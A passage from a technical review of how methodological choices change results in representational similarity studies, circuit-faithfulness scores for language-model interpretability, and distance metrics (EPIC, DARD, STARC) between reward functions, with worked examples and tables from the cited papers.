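| Minimum length, 0 to 100 ms | 0.92 (8 only) | – | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Distance used for the map | 0.93 | – | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that model rankings are stable but language rankings are not. A paper's claim that a speech model represents Thai vowels better than Polish ones could therefore depend on a minimum length that the paper does not report.

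Both conclusions need qualification. Untrained networks score far below trained ones under most settings, which makes the ranking of all 27 look more stable than the ranking of the models researchers would choose between. With only 15 languages, the correlation of 0.43 has an interval from −0.14 to 0.81, which includes zero.

The table also limits the paper's main argument. Khaous and Wisniewski acknowledge that with 14 vowels, switching from RSA to Procrustes changes the ranking of models more than drawing new vowels does. The choice of vowels has more influence than the metric on the size of the gap, but it has more influence on rankings only when there are very few vowels.

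Choosing layers can also inflate a model's lead. Reporting each speech model at its best layer accounted for 46% of the typical margin over spectral features, which have only one layer. The paper says that none of 32 comparisons survived a switch to matched depth. However, losing 46% would still leave the typical speech model ahead, and an appendix says no baseline challenged a speech model under either rule. The paper may have meant that none of the comparisons reversed. The order did change in a test on simple generated images, where the vision model ResNet-50 beat raw pixels 0.731 to 0.693 at its best layer but fell to 0.605 at matched depth.

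### What the controls and the preregistration caught

Khaous and Wisniewski recommend a noise ceiling as a control. They split the recordings in half, built a vowel map from each half and measured how well the two maps agreed. The median reliability was 0.997, so random error in the map can't explain the results. The check can't detect an error that recurs in both halves, such as when software consistently mislabels one resonance as another.

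They also registered ten predictions before computing the results, although outsiders have no record to check for two of them. Five predictions failed, four held in part and one was not tested. Because of the preregistration, they did not report a correlation near −0.9 between the number of categories and the variation between draws, which disappeared in the registered test that held the number of categories fixed. The preregistration also kept them from redefining a group of models late in the project, when they noticed that two of the "self-supervised" models had learned from transcripts.

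Some errors got past it. In one language, they averaged the two sides differently, which made an effect look four times its true size. The inflated effect was the motivating result of a draft for six weeks. Another error came from storing numbers with too few digits. In untrained networks the vowel vectors point in almost the same direction, so some cosine distances are around 0.000001, and rounding determined their order. Fixing this moved one score from 0.794 to 0.891, though the scores in the paper changed by at most 0.0066.

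This is anisotropy again, but the published protocol does not mention centering the representations, and Khaous and Wisniewski list their normalization among the choices they did not test. The untrained networks set the bottom of the anchored scale, so centering could change every percentage on it.

### Beyond vowels

Most comparisons of language models use hundreds or thousands of separate texts rather than a few category averages. Researchers then don't have to decide how to group the items, but they still choose which texts to include. With many inputs, the result depends less on which ones are randomly drawn. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models was stable across random subsets of 10,000 images, while a version that focuses on close neighbors needed 30,000.

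Random subsets of one dataset are a mild test, however, because a different kind of input could change the result much more. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) note in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* that studies typically use one data distribution and one metric. Input choices have already mattered in the debates over language models, where Koepke and colleagues searched larger collections and Mitra and Kumar kept only the tokens that both texts shared.

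Studies of concepts in language models resemble the vowel study more closely, because they often average words into categories and exclude small categories. But they have no equivalent of the vowel map, so they can show that a conclusion changes with the list of words, but not which list gives the right arrangement.

Khaous and Wisniewski's central argument doesn't depend on vowels. No similarity measure can correct a choice that researchers make before they apply it. Once they have chosen the items to compare, a better measure still helps, as Procrustes did in the BERT experiment.

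## How much of a model does a circuit explain? Zero points, averages and output measures

Interpretability researchers also test explanations by switching off parts of a model and checking whether the rest can still do a task. A small set of parts that can do the task alone is called a circuit, and researchers propose it as the explanation of the behavior. A correct circuit could help them find out why a model makes a particular mistake. They usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's behavior that it reproduces by itself.

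The most studied circuit in a language model was reported to explain 87% of the model's performance on the circuit's task, but reasonable changes to the measurement push that figure above 100% or below 0%.

### The name task and the percentage recovered

In 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The proposed circuit has 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between word positions. Some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

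Researchers test such a circuit by ablation, which means running the model on the sentence while overwriting the outputs of all components outside the circuit. The new values may be zeros, averages over many prompts, or the values the same components take on a different prompt. Researchers call the last option resample ablation or activation patching. They can also patch in the other direction, copying values from the original prompt into a run on an altered one to see which values restore the answer.

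A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The IOI studies measure

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

At 0, the two names are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds in favor of Mary by about 2.7. Faithfulness is then

percent recovered = 100 × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference)

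This normalization depends on two choices, setting 0% at no preference between the names and 100% at the full model's preference. A circuit can score outside this range. It scores below 0% if it prefers John, and above 100% if it prefers Mary more strongly than the full model does.

Even a score of exactly 100% doesn't show that a circuit is complete, because GPT-2 also has heads that reduce the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. If the helpful components add 8 to the logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 4, the full model's logit difference is 4. A circuit with no harmful components and only enough helpful ones to add 4 would also score 100%. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this an unsolved problem.

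### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues overwrote whole attention heads with averages and kept each circuit head active only at the word positions where their hypothesis gave it a role. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) changed these choices one at a time in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

Overwriting individual connections between components (edges) instead of whole components (nodes) raised the score substantially. With edges at specific positions, the median was well above 100%, which is awkward because the published hypothesis is stated in terms of edges, so this version tests it most directly. Overwriting with resampled values gave lower scores than overwriting with averages, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Overwriting at every word position also lowered the score, and some combinations of these choices gave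 scores below 0%.

Smaller details also affected the score. It was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second, and it rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages. The original study had used about seven prompts per sentence template.

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation procedure by six choices, including the kind of component, the replacement value and the word positions. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination, though some combinations differed in only one choice. Wang and colleagues disclosed their procedure, but they measured the 87% with only one combination. A difference between that figure and another study's percentage could therefore come from the procedures as well as the circuits.

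### Ratio of means or mean of ratios

The order of averaging also changes the result. Suppose that the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged first and divided afterwards:

(3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) = 89%

Dividing first and averaging afterwards gives

(3/4 + 1/0.5) / 2 = (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%

The ratio of means is a weighted average of the two percentages, with weights of 4 and 0.5. It therefore weights each prompt by how strongly the model prefers the right name, while the mean of ratios weights every prompt equally. Miller and colleagues found that the mean of ratios gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit.

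The mean of ratios is also unstable. If the model's second logit difference were 0.01 instead of 0.5, that prompt would score 10,000% and the mean of ratios would be about 5,000%, while the ratio of means would be 99.8%. But a ratio of means can hide errors that cancel. In the original example, a circuit with logit differences of 0.5 and 4 would score 100% on the ratio of means, even though both values are far from the model's.

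Miller and colleagues found such variation in practice, with scores of tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and urged researchers to report the worst case too.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced the extreme scores mostly to small denominators. The scores varied enormously even when they built a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging across prompts could not be the cause. For one prompt, the error was 27% of the model's behavior with a 31-edge circuit and about 8,000% with a larger one. The worst scores came from prompts on which the denominator, the full model's behavior, was close to zero. Before division, the difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others.

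This explains the extreme percentages well, but it doesn't show that circuits handle near-ties correctly. If the model's output is nearly tied and the circuit's isn't, the mismatch may be real even though dividing by a tiny number exaggerates it.

### What each replacement value leaves in place

A head's output on a given prompt is its average output plus a deviation specific to that prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, points out that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation replaces the deviation with one from another prompt. Like centering, the choice of ablation determines which point counts as "no information". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model.

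Resampling can also give the model misleading information. In a task with three possible sports, mean-ablating the whole model reduced its accuracy to about a third, the level expected from guessing, while resampling from athletes in other sports reduced it to zero.

Miller and colleagues showed that the "true" circuit can depend on what replaces an edge's value, even when researchers know exactly how the model works. They used tiny transformers compiled from written programs instead of trained. One of these models reports, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. An edge from its input to an attention head carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The edge counts as part of the circuit if researchers set it to zero, which destroys the position information, but not if they resample its value from another input, which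 changes nothing.

An earlier study by Conmy and colleagues counted that edge as part of the correct circuit, but tested three search algorithms that used resampling or approximated it. None of them fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues removed the edges that resampling doesn't require, and all three algorithms recovered the remaining circuit perfectly. But Miller and colleagues also changed two of the algorithms to work on edges instead of nodes, so the replacement value may not account for all of the improvement in those two.

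Different scores therefore don't necessarily mean that anyone made an error. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit tested with zero ablation has to include the model's decision to output a name, while one tested with mean ablation only has to explain how the model picks the right name once that decision is made. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point about patching. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" helps find where the model processes the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian helps find where it processes the language.

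This defense covers the replacement value and the choice of prompts. It doesn't cover the number of prompts in an average, which affects how precisely researchers estimate a quantity but not which quantity they estimate. It also doesn't justify testing nodes when the hypothesis is about edges. If researchers use two ablations to answer different questions, the resulting percentages don't belong in the same ranking.

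Newer studies show that some findings depend on the choice of ablation and others don't. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs they came from. This advantage was significant in every model under resampling, not significant in any under mean ablation, and absent under zero ablation. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a control set of heads with almost no measured importance beat the proposed circuit on several languages under zero ablation. By contrast, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that make a model add one to every sum after it sees examples that do so, and found that removing them completely restored ordinary addition under all three ablations tested.

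### Probability or logit difference

Researchers must also choose how to measure the output. Meng and colleagues, who developed the ROME editing method, had argued that language models retrieve facts mainly at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". They added random noise to the subject's input vectors, then restored the model's internal values one place at a time to see where this brought back the answer.

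Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 XL with two corruptions and two output measures. They summed the restoring effects over all layers at the last subject token, then divided this total by the corresponding sum for the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token matters more.

| Corruption of the subject | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
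|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| A similar subject, such as the Colosseum | 4.33 | 1.22 |

When researchers add noise, the last token matters more if they measure probability and less if they measure logit difference. When they substitute the subject instead, the last token matters more on both measures, but the gap is much smaller in logit difference.

Probability doesn't rise in proportion to the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. For example, if a corrupted model choosing between two answers has a logit difference of −4, the right answer has a probability of 1.8%. If patching the last token adds 4 to the logit difference, and patching each of three middle tokens separately adds 2, the ratio of the last token's effect to the middle tokens' combined effect is 4/6,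 or 0.67. In probability, the last-token patch adds 48 points and the middle-token patches add 10 each, so the ratio is about 1.6. When the starting probability is low, measuring in probability favors a single large effect over several moderate ones.

Probability also makes components that work against the right answer hard to detect. After Zhang and Nanda swapped the names in the IOI task, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than that. One of the two known harmful heads lowered it by 0.022, which was below their detection threshold of 0.027. They detected both heads with the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

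Logit difference can also mislead, because a patch can increase it without raising the right answer's logit. When the prompt names the wrong subject, the model gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, and a patch that merely damages the model can narrow that gap. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each logit separately.

Zhang and Nanda recommended measuring effects by logit difference, and corrupting prompts by swapping in a similar subject instead of adding noise. They suspected that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. In the IOI task, the heads that copy the name normally gave the correct name 58% of their attention. Under noise, they gave the two names 26% and 21%.

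### What the benchmarks standardized

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, turned much of this advice into fixed rules. MIB supplies the tasks and pairs each prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt that provides the replacement values. It measures logit difference m and defines faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

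where "empty" is the model with every component ablated. This moves the zero. Suppose that the full model has a logit difference of 4, a circuit has 2, and the fully ablated model has −4 because the counterfactual favors the other answer. The older formula gives 50%, and MIB's gives 6/8, or 75%.

Mueller and colleagues also noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the components that help with a task, and reproducing everything the model does, including what hurts. They introduced one score for each. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share k of the model's edges, then

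CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk, where higher is better

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk, where 0 is best

Averaging over sizes keeps researchers from choosing a size that makes their method look good. But circuits with more than 20% of the edges make up 80% of the range. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upward, its CMD would be about 0.015, close to the best results. CMD therefore depends little on the very small circuits that people can most easily read.

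MIB also reports a null baseline of about 0.7 CMD for random circuits, compared with 0.03 for several good methods on the IOI task in GPT-2. One search method reached 0.03 with counterfactual values, but 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with "optimal" constants, which are trained to do as little damage as possible. Mueller and colleagues expected this gap because MIB evaluates every circuit with counterfactual values. The result confirms the lesson of the compiled models, but it doesn't show that counterfactual values are best for every purpose.

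Other groups have adopted these scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD averaged over three random seeds, and a 2025 competition used both scores to compare eight methods from three teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the competition's results, which show that scores can fall outside the range of 0 to 100% even when both endpoints are fixed. On the IOI task in Gemma-2, the best CPR was 3.20, so the circuits favored the right answer, on average, more than three times as strongly as the full model did.

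The same method had a CMD of 0.04 on that task. CPR can't differ from 1 by more than CMD when both are computed on the same set of circuits, so the two scores must come from different circuits. The circuits for CPR were probably built from the edges with the most positive effects, and those for CMD from the edges with the largest effects in either direction. A reader who saw both scores could easily assume they described the same circuit.

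Users also disagree about what CMD rewards. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalize a method for correctly finding harmful components, because including them lowers the circuit's performance. Outside the benchmark, practice still varies. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (November 2026) observes that papers often do not state the replacement value, output measure or reference data explicitly.

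### Does the same search find the same circuit?

The circuit that a search finds can change even when the score is fixed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated automated searches on three models and three tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap was 0.56 when they redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset, and about 0.8 both for new datasets and for paraphrased prompts. These averages may not be comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out one of the tasks.

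Their comparison of settings separates the effect of the replacement value from that of averaging. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task about choosing a later year, a search with mean ablation and summed edge scores found 28 edges. Switching to resampling gave 16 edges with an overlap of 0.571, which is 16/28, so all 16 were among the original 28. Also switching from the sum to the median gave 10 edges, only three of them shared with the first circuit (an overlap of 0.086). In this case, the way of averaging changed the circuit far more than the replacement value did, but the error rate did not reveal this, since all three circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts.

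Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap across at least 100 redrawn datasets and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Wu and colleagues found larger differences between sentence templates. When GPT-2 small chose between singular and plural verbs, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. They conclude that a task may not have a single complete circuit. But circuits with little overlap can still behave similarly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on other variants of the same task, and transfer failed in both directions for only seven of 136 pairs of variants.

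### High scores and missed errors

The most direct challenge to the percentage itself is *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, September 2026), which tests whether IOI circuits also reproduce the model's mistakes. The table gives faithfulness (the full model scores 1) for Wang and colleagues' circuit and three circuits found by automated searches. The last two columns show how often each circuit made the same mistake as the model.

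| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resampling | Optimal constants | Errors reproduced, mean | Errors reproduced, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 | 11.4% | 17.6% |

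The choice of ablation value changes the ranking of the circuits. Edge Pruning's circuit is farthest from 1 under mean ablation and closest to it under resampling, while the handmade circuit drops from second place to last. Resampling favors EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, whose circuits the researchers had selected partly for their resampling scores. But Edge Pruning also rises from last to second when optimal constants replace the means, and the researchers did not use optimal constants to select the circuits.

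Under mean ablation, the handmade circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. With resampling, agreement fell to 91.2% on the correctly answered prompts and rose to 40.6% on the others. The circuit therefore reproduced more of the model's errors with resampling, even though its faithfulness score was worse.

Models tend to make mistakes when they are nearly undecided, and any small disturbance can then flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers on which the model was equally undecided. The gap remained for every IOI circuit in the table, though it shrank in several other tasks. So near-ties can't fully explain the missed errors, even if they explain most of the extreme percentages that Wu and colleagues studied.

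Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the handmade circuit lacked. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a word position raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. The model got only 225 of the 26,000 test prompts wrong, so the larger circuit reproduced about 137 more of its errors and about 106 fewer of its correct answers. Agreement averaged over all prompts rose by only about 0.1 percentage points.

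## When are two reward functions the same? Three distances and what they ignore

Alignment researchers also need to compare the goals that AI systems are trained to pursue. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each step, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks nobody can write down the right function, so researchers learn one from human data, such as choices between pairs of behaviors. They then want to know how close the learned function is to the intended one.

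The usual check is to train a system on the learned reward and score its behavior with the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead. A good reward fails the check if the training goes badly, and a bad reward can pass it. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The system still chooses A, so the mistake shows only when A becomes unavailable.

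They proposed measuring the distance between the two reward functions directly, without training anything. That requires deciding which differences between rewards don't count.

### Rewards that look different and are equivalent

A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the transition from state s to state s′ by action a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ is a number below 1, so later rewards count less.

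Replacing R with 10R + 3 multiplies every policy's return by 10 and adds the same amount, 3/(1 − γ), to each. The best policy therefore stays the best. A less obvious change is potential shaping, which gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds a bonus to every transition:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Engineers use such bonuses to speed up learning, for example by rewarding each step toward a goal. Along a path, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after T steps the discounted bonuses add up to

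γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term vanishes as T grows, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't control. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes the best policy, and that any other bonus changes it for some reward and environment.

The argument about constants assumes a task that never ends. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that per-step bonuses can favor delay in tasks that do end. If a robot receives an extra 3 points per step until it finishes, it has a reason not to finish.

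### EPIC on a problem with two states

Gleave and colleagues call their distance EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Suppose an agent can be on the left or the right and chooses its next position at each step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The reward R gives 1 for every step that ends on the right. The shaped version of R uses a potential of 0 on the left and 4 on the right. A third reward, "shuttle", gives 1 only for moving from left to right.

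| Move | R | 10R + 3 | R, shaped | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Left to right | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Right to left | 0 | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| Right to right | 1 | 13 | −1 | 0 |

Under the first three rewards, the best policy is to go right and stay there, but under the shuttle reward it is to go back and forth forever.

EPIC starts by putting each reward into a canonical form, which is the same for all shaped versions of a reward:

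C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from a reference distribution that the analyst chooses. The formula adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts γ times the overall average. With both states equally likely, the shaped reward averages 1.5 for moves out of the left state, −2.5 for moves out of the right state, and −0.5 overall. Its value of 3 for moving from left to right becomes

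3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5

The same calculation for R gives 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25, which is also 0.5. The results for the other three moves match too, so the calculation has removed the shaping.

EPIC then correlates the two canonical forms over a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts the Pearson correlation ρ into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. Correlation ignores scale and added constants, so 10R + 3 is also at distance 0 from R.

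| Compared with R | Euclidean distance | Pearson distance, no canonical form | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10R + 3 | 17.5 | 0 | 0 |
| R, shaped | 4.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Shuttle | 1 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The only reward that leads to different behavior is the closest to R in Euclidean distance. Pearson distance on its own is unaffected by the rescaling, but it barely separates harmless shaping from a real difference.

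The value of 0.53 depends on choices that are not part of either reward. It falls to 0.17 if the reference and coverage distributions put the agent on the left 90% of the time. It rises to 0.67 if we keep the even distribution but raise γ to 0.9.

Gleave and colleagues tested how the choice of distribution affects the distance in a simulated maze, using transitions from random behavior, from an expert and from a mixture of the two. The distances for four learned rewards changed by less than a factor of two, and their order stayed the same. They also built a reward called Mirage to break the method. It matches the true reward except near a false goal, which gives more reward than the real one. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 with random behavior, 0.00005 with the expert and 0.397 with the mixture, because only the mixture visited the false goal often enough. With random behavior,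 Mirage had a smaller distance than any learned reward, yet a policy trained on it had an average return of about −30, compared with −5 for one trained on the true reward.

They also proved that a small distance limits the regret, which is the return lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

K measures how much more often the best policies make some transition than the coverage distribution includes it. In the example, K is 8 with a uniform coverage distribution. If we take ‖R‖ as the root mean square of the reward, the bound for the shuttle reward is 95. The actual loss, averaged over the two starting states, is 1, and no policy can lose more than 2. The theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it gives no useful bound at ordinary distances.

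### Rewards for impossible moves

In the example, the agent can reach either state from the other. In most environments, drawing two states at random produces a jump that can't happen, such as a robot moving across a room in an instant. A learned reward has never seen such jumps, so its values for them are arbitrary, and EPIC averages over them. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, to avoid this. It keeps the Pearson distance but uses a model of the environment to draw the next states in the canonical form:

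C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is a state it could reach from s′. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but those states are at least close together.

Wulfe and colleagues trained two reward functions for a simulated robot arm, one by regression on reward labels and the other from preferences. They measured each one's distance from the true reward, using transitions from random or expert behavior, and trained a policy with each learned reward.

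| Learned reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | DARD, random | DARD, expert | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.050 | 0.184 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.064 | 0.251 | 32.8 |

EPIC places the preference-trained reward closer to the true reward, although the policy trained on it did far worse. DARD ranks the two rewards correctly, but its distances give little indication of the size of the difference. With random behavior, the distances imply correlations of 0.995 and 0.992 with the true reward, while the returns differ by a factor of 2.5.

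A second environment, in which an agent avoids bouncing balls, gives better evidence about the cause. The regression reward had an EPIC distance of 0.690 there, almost the value for unrelated rewards, but a policy trained on it performed at least as well as one trained on the true reward. Training the same kind of model on impossible transitions as well reduced the distance to 0.014, so the large distance came from transitions that never occur.

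Gleave and colleagues had included such moves on purpose, because a move that is impossible in training may become possible later. In their example, two rewards for walking along a cliff lead to the same path on firm ground but to different paths if the agent can slip. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. DARD is suitable only if the environment will stay roughly the same. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, since the comparison then picks up noise. The maze from the EPIC experiments has this problem.

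### STARC and worst-case regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, whose authors include Gleave, described a whole family of distances. The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. A STARC metric has three parts:

- A canonicalization c, which must be linear and must give two rewards the same form exactly when they differ only in ways that can't affect any policy's return relative to another's.
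- A normalization, which divides c(R) by its size under some norm. (A norm is a way of measuring a vector's length.)
- A distance between the results, which must stay within constant factors of some norm.

The canonicalization has to remove more than shaping. Suppose an action leads left or right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for landing on the right and 0 for the left has the same expected value as the reverse, so the two rewards are equivalent in this environment. Rewards for impossible transitions don't matter either. EPIC and DARD do not remove all such differences.

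One canonicalization that does is called VAL, for value-adjusted levelling. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is the state that follows s and a. In the example with two states, this gives the same canonical forms as EPIC, because the agent can make every move and always lands where it chose. The norm still matters. If we halve each distance to match EPIC's scale, the shuttle reward is 0.53 from R with the familiar Euclidean norm (L2), 0.50 with the sum of absolute values (L1) and 0.67 with the largest absolute value (L∞).

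The main theorems link distance to regret from both sides. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's return under R₁ and R₂. If R₂ prefers policy π₂ to π₁, then the loss under R₁ satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

There is also always a pair of policies whose loss is at least L times the same product. The positive constants U and L depend on the environment and the metric but not on the rewards. A STARC distance is therefore zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small.

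EPIC has neither guarantee when we measure the loss against the range of possible returns. Two rewards can disagree about every possible move but give the same enormous bonus for teleporting, which is impossible. The bonus dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is almost zero even though each reward's best policy is the other's worst. The earlier regret theorem still holds because its bound multiplies the distance by ‖R‖, which the bonus makes large.

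The theorems also imply that all STARC metrics agree up to constant factors. But nobody knows how large the factors are in a given environment, so we can't tell from the theory whether a distance of 0.1 is good.

### Which step matters most

Skalse and colleagues tested how well different combinations of canonicalization, normalization and norm track regret. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. They used six canonicalizations and seven normalizations, counting "none" as an option in each, and six norms for the distance, half of which weight each transition by its probability.

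That makes 252 combinations, but the results cover 222. All 30 missing combinations involve the "minimal" method, which searches for the smallest equivalent reward. The paper attributes 12 of them to an optimization that didn't converge and doesn't explain the other 18.

The table shows each combination's correlation with regret. "VAL, shaping only" omits the averaging over next states.

| Canonicalization | L2 for both steps | Best norms | Worst norms | L2 distance, no normalization |
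|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 | 0.304 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 | 0.122 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 | 0.125 |
| Minimal, shaping only | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.489 | – |
| VAL, shaping only | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 | 0.123 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 | 0.146 |

Normalization mattered most. Without it, the correlation for VAL fell from 0.856 to 0.146, below the 0.304 for unprocessed rewards. With normalization, canonicalization raised the correlation from 0.618 to between 0.778 and 0.856.

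The choice of norms mattered little for VAL but a great deal for the others. The worst results came from normalizing with a weighted norm, which ignores impossible transitions, and then measuring the distance with an unweighted one, which counts them. VAL gives a transition the same value whatever its next state, so the weighting makes no difference for L1 and L2. The eight VAL metrics that the paper counts among the ten best are therefore only two metrics, each listed four times.

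Changing the norm can reverse the ranking of methods. With L2 throughout, VAL beats DARD by 0.856 to 0.782. But DARD reaches 0.861 with L1 normalization and a weighted L1 distance, which is higher than VAL with L2. Gleave et al. and Wulfe et al. stated that they used the Pearson distance, which amounts to L2 for EPIC, but they didn't test other norms within their methods.

The test also favors VAL. In these environments an action can lead to only about five of the 32 states, and the rewards for the impossible transitions are mostly random numbers. The researchers measured regret in the same environment that VAL used, so they did not test robustness to a changed environment, which is EPIC's main purpose.

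### What a user has to report

A reported distance means little unless the reader knows the discount, the norms used for normalization and distance, and the distribution of transitions. EPIC uses two distributions, one for the averages in the canonical form and one for the correlation. Skalse and colleagues note that the original EPIC paper is somewhat ambiguous about whether the two should be the same, and that some of its theoretical results fail if they differ. DARD also needs a model of the environment, and VAL needs a policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets a good example by using one specified STARC metric for its proofs, based on the canonical form with the smallest L2 norm. That version required too much computation for Skalse and colleagues to include in their experiment.

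The measured distance also depends on how researchers estimate it. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) considers a grid of 100 squares, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The paper shows that EPIC's canonical form keeps a remnant of the shaping if the starting states and next states have different distributions. In the exact formula this remnant is a constant, so the Pearson distance removes it. But when the averages for different states are estimated from different incomplete samples, the remnant varies from state to state, and the Pearson distance no longer removes it.

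STARC metrics are also hard to estimate in large environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, though the correct value is 0. A random reward scored 1.38 and the exact opposite of the true reward scored 1.71, out of a maximum of 2. The estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but a reader who saw only the 0.90 would conclude that two equivalent rewards were very different. Reporting the estimate for a shaped copy alongside the main result would prevent this.

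### Why language-model rewards are rarely compared this way

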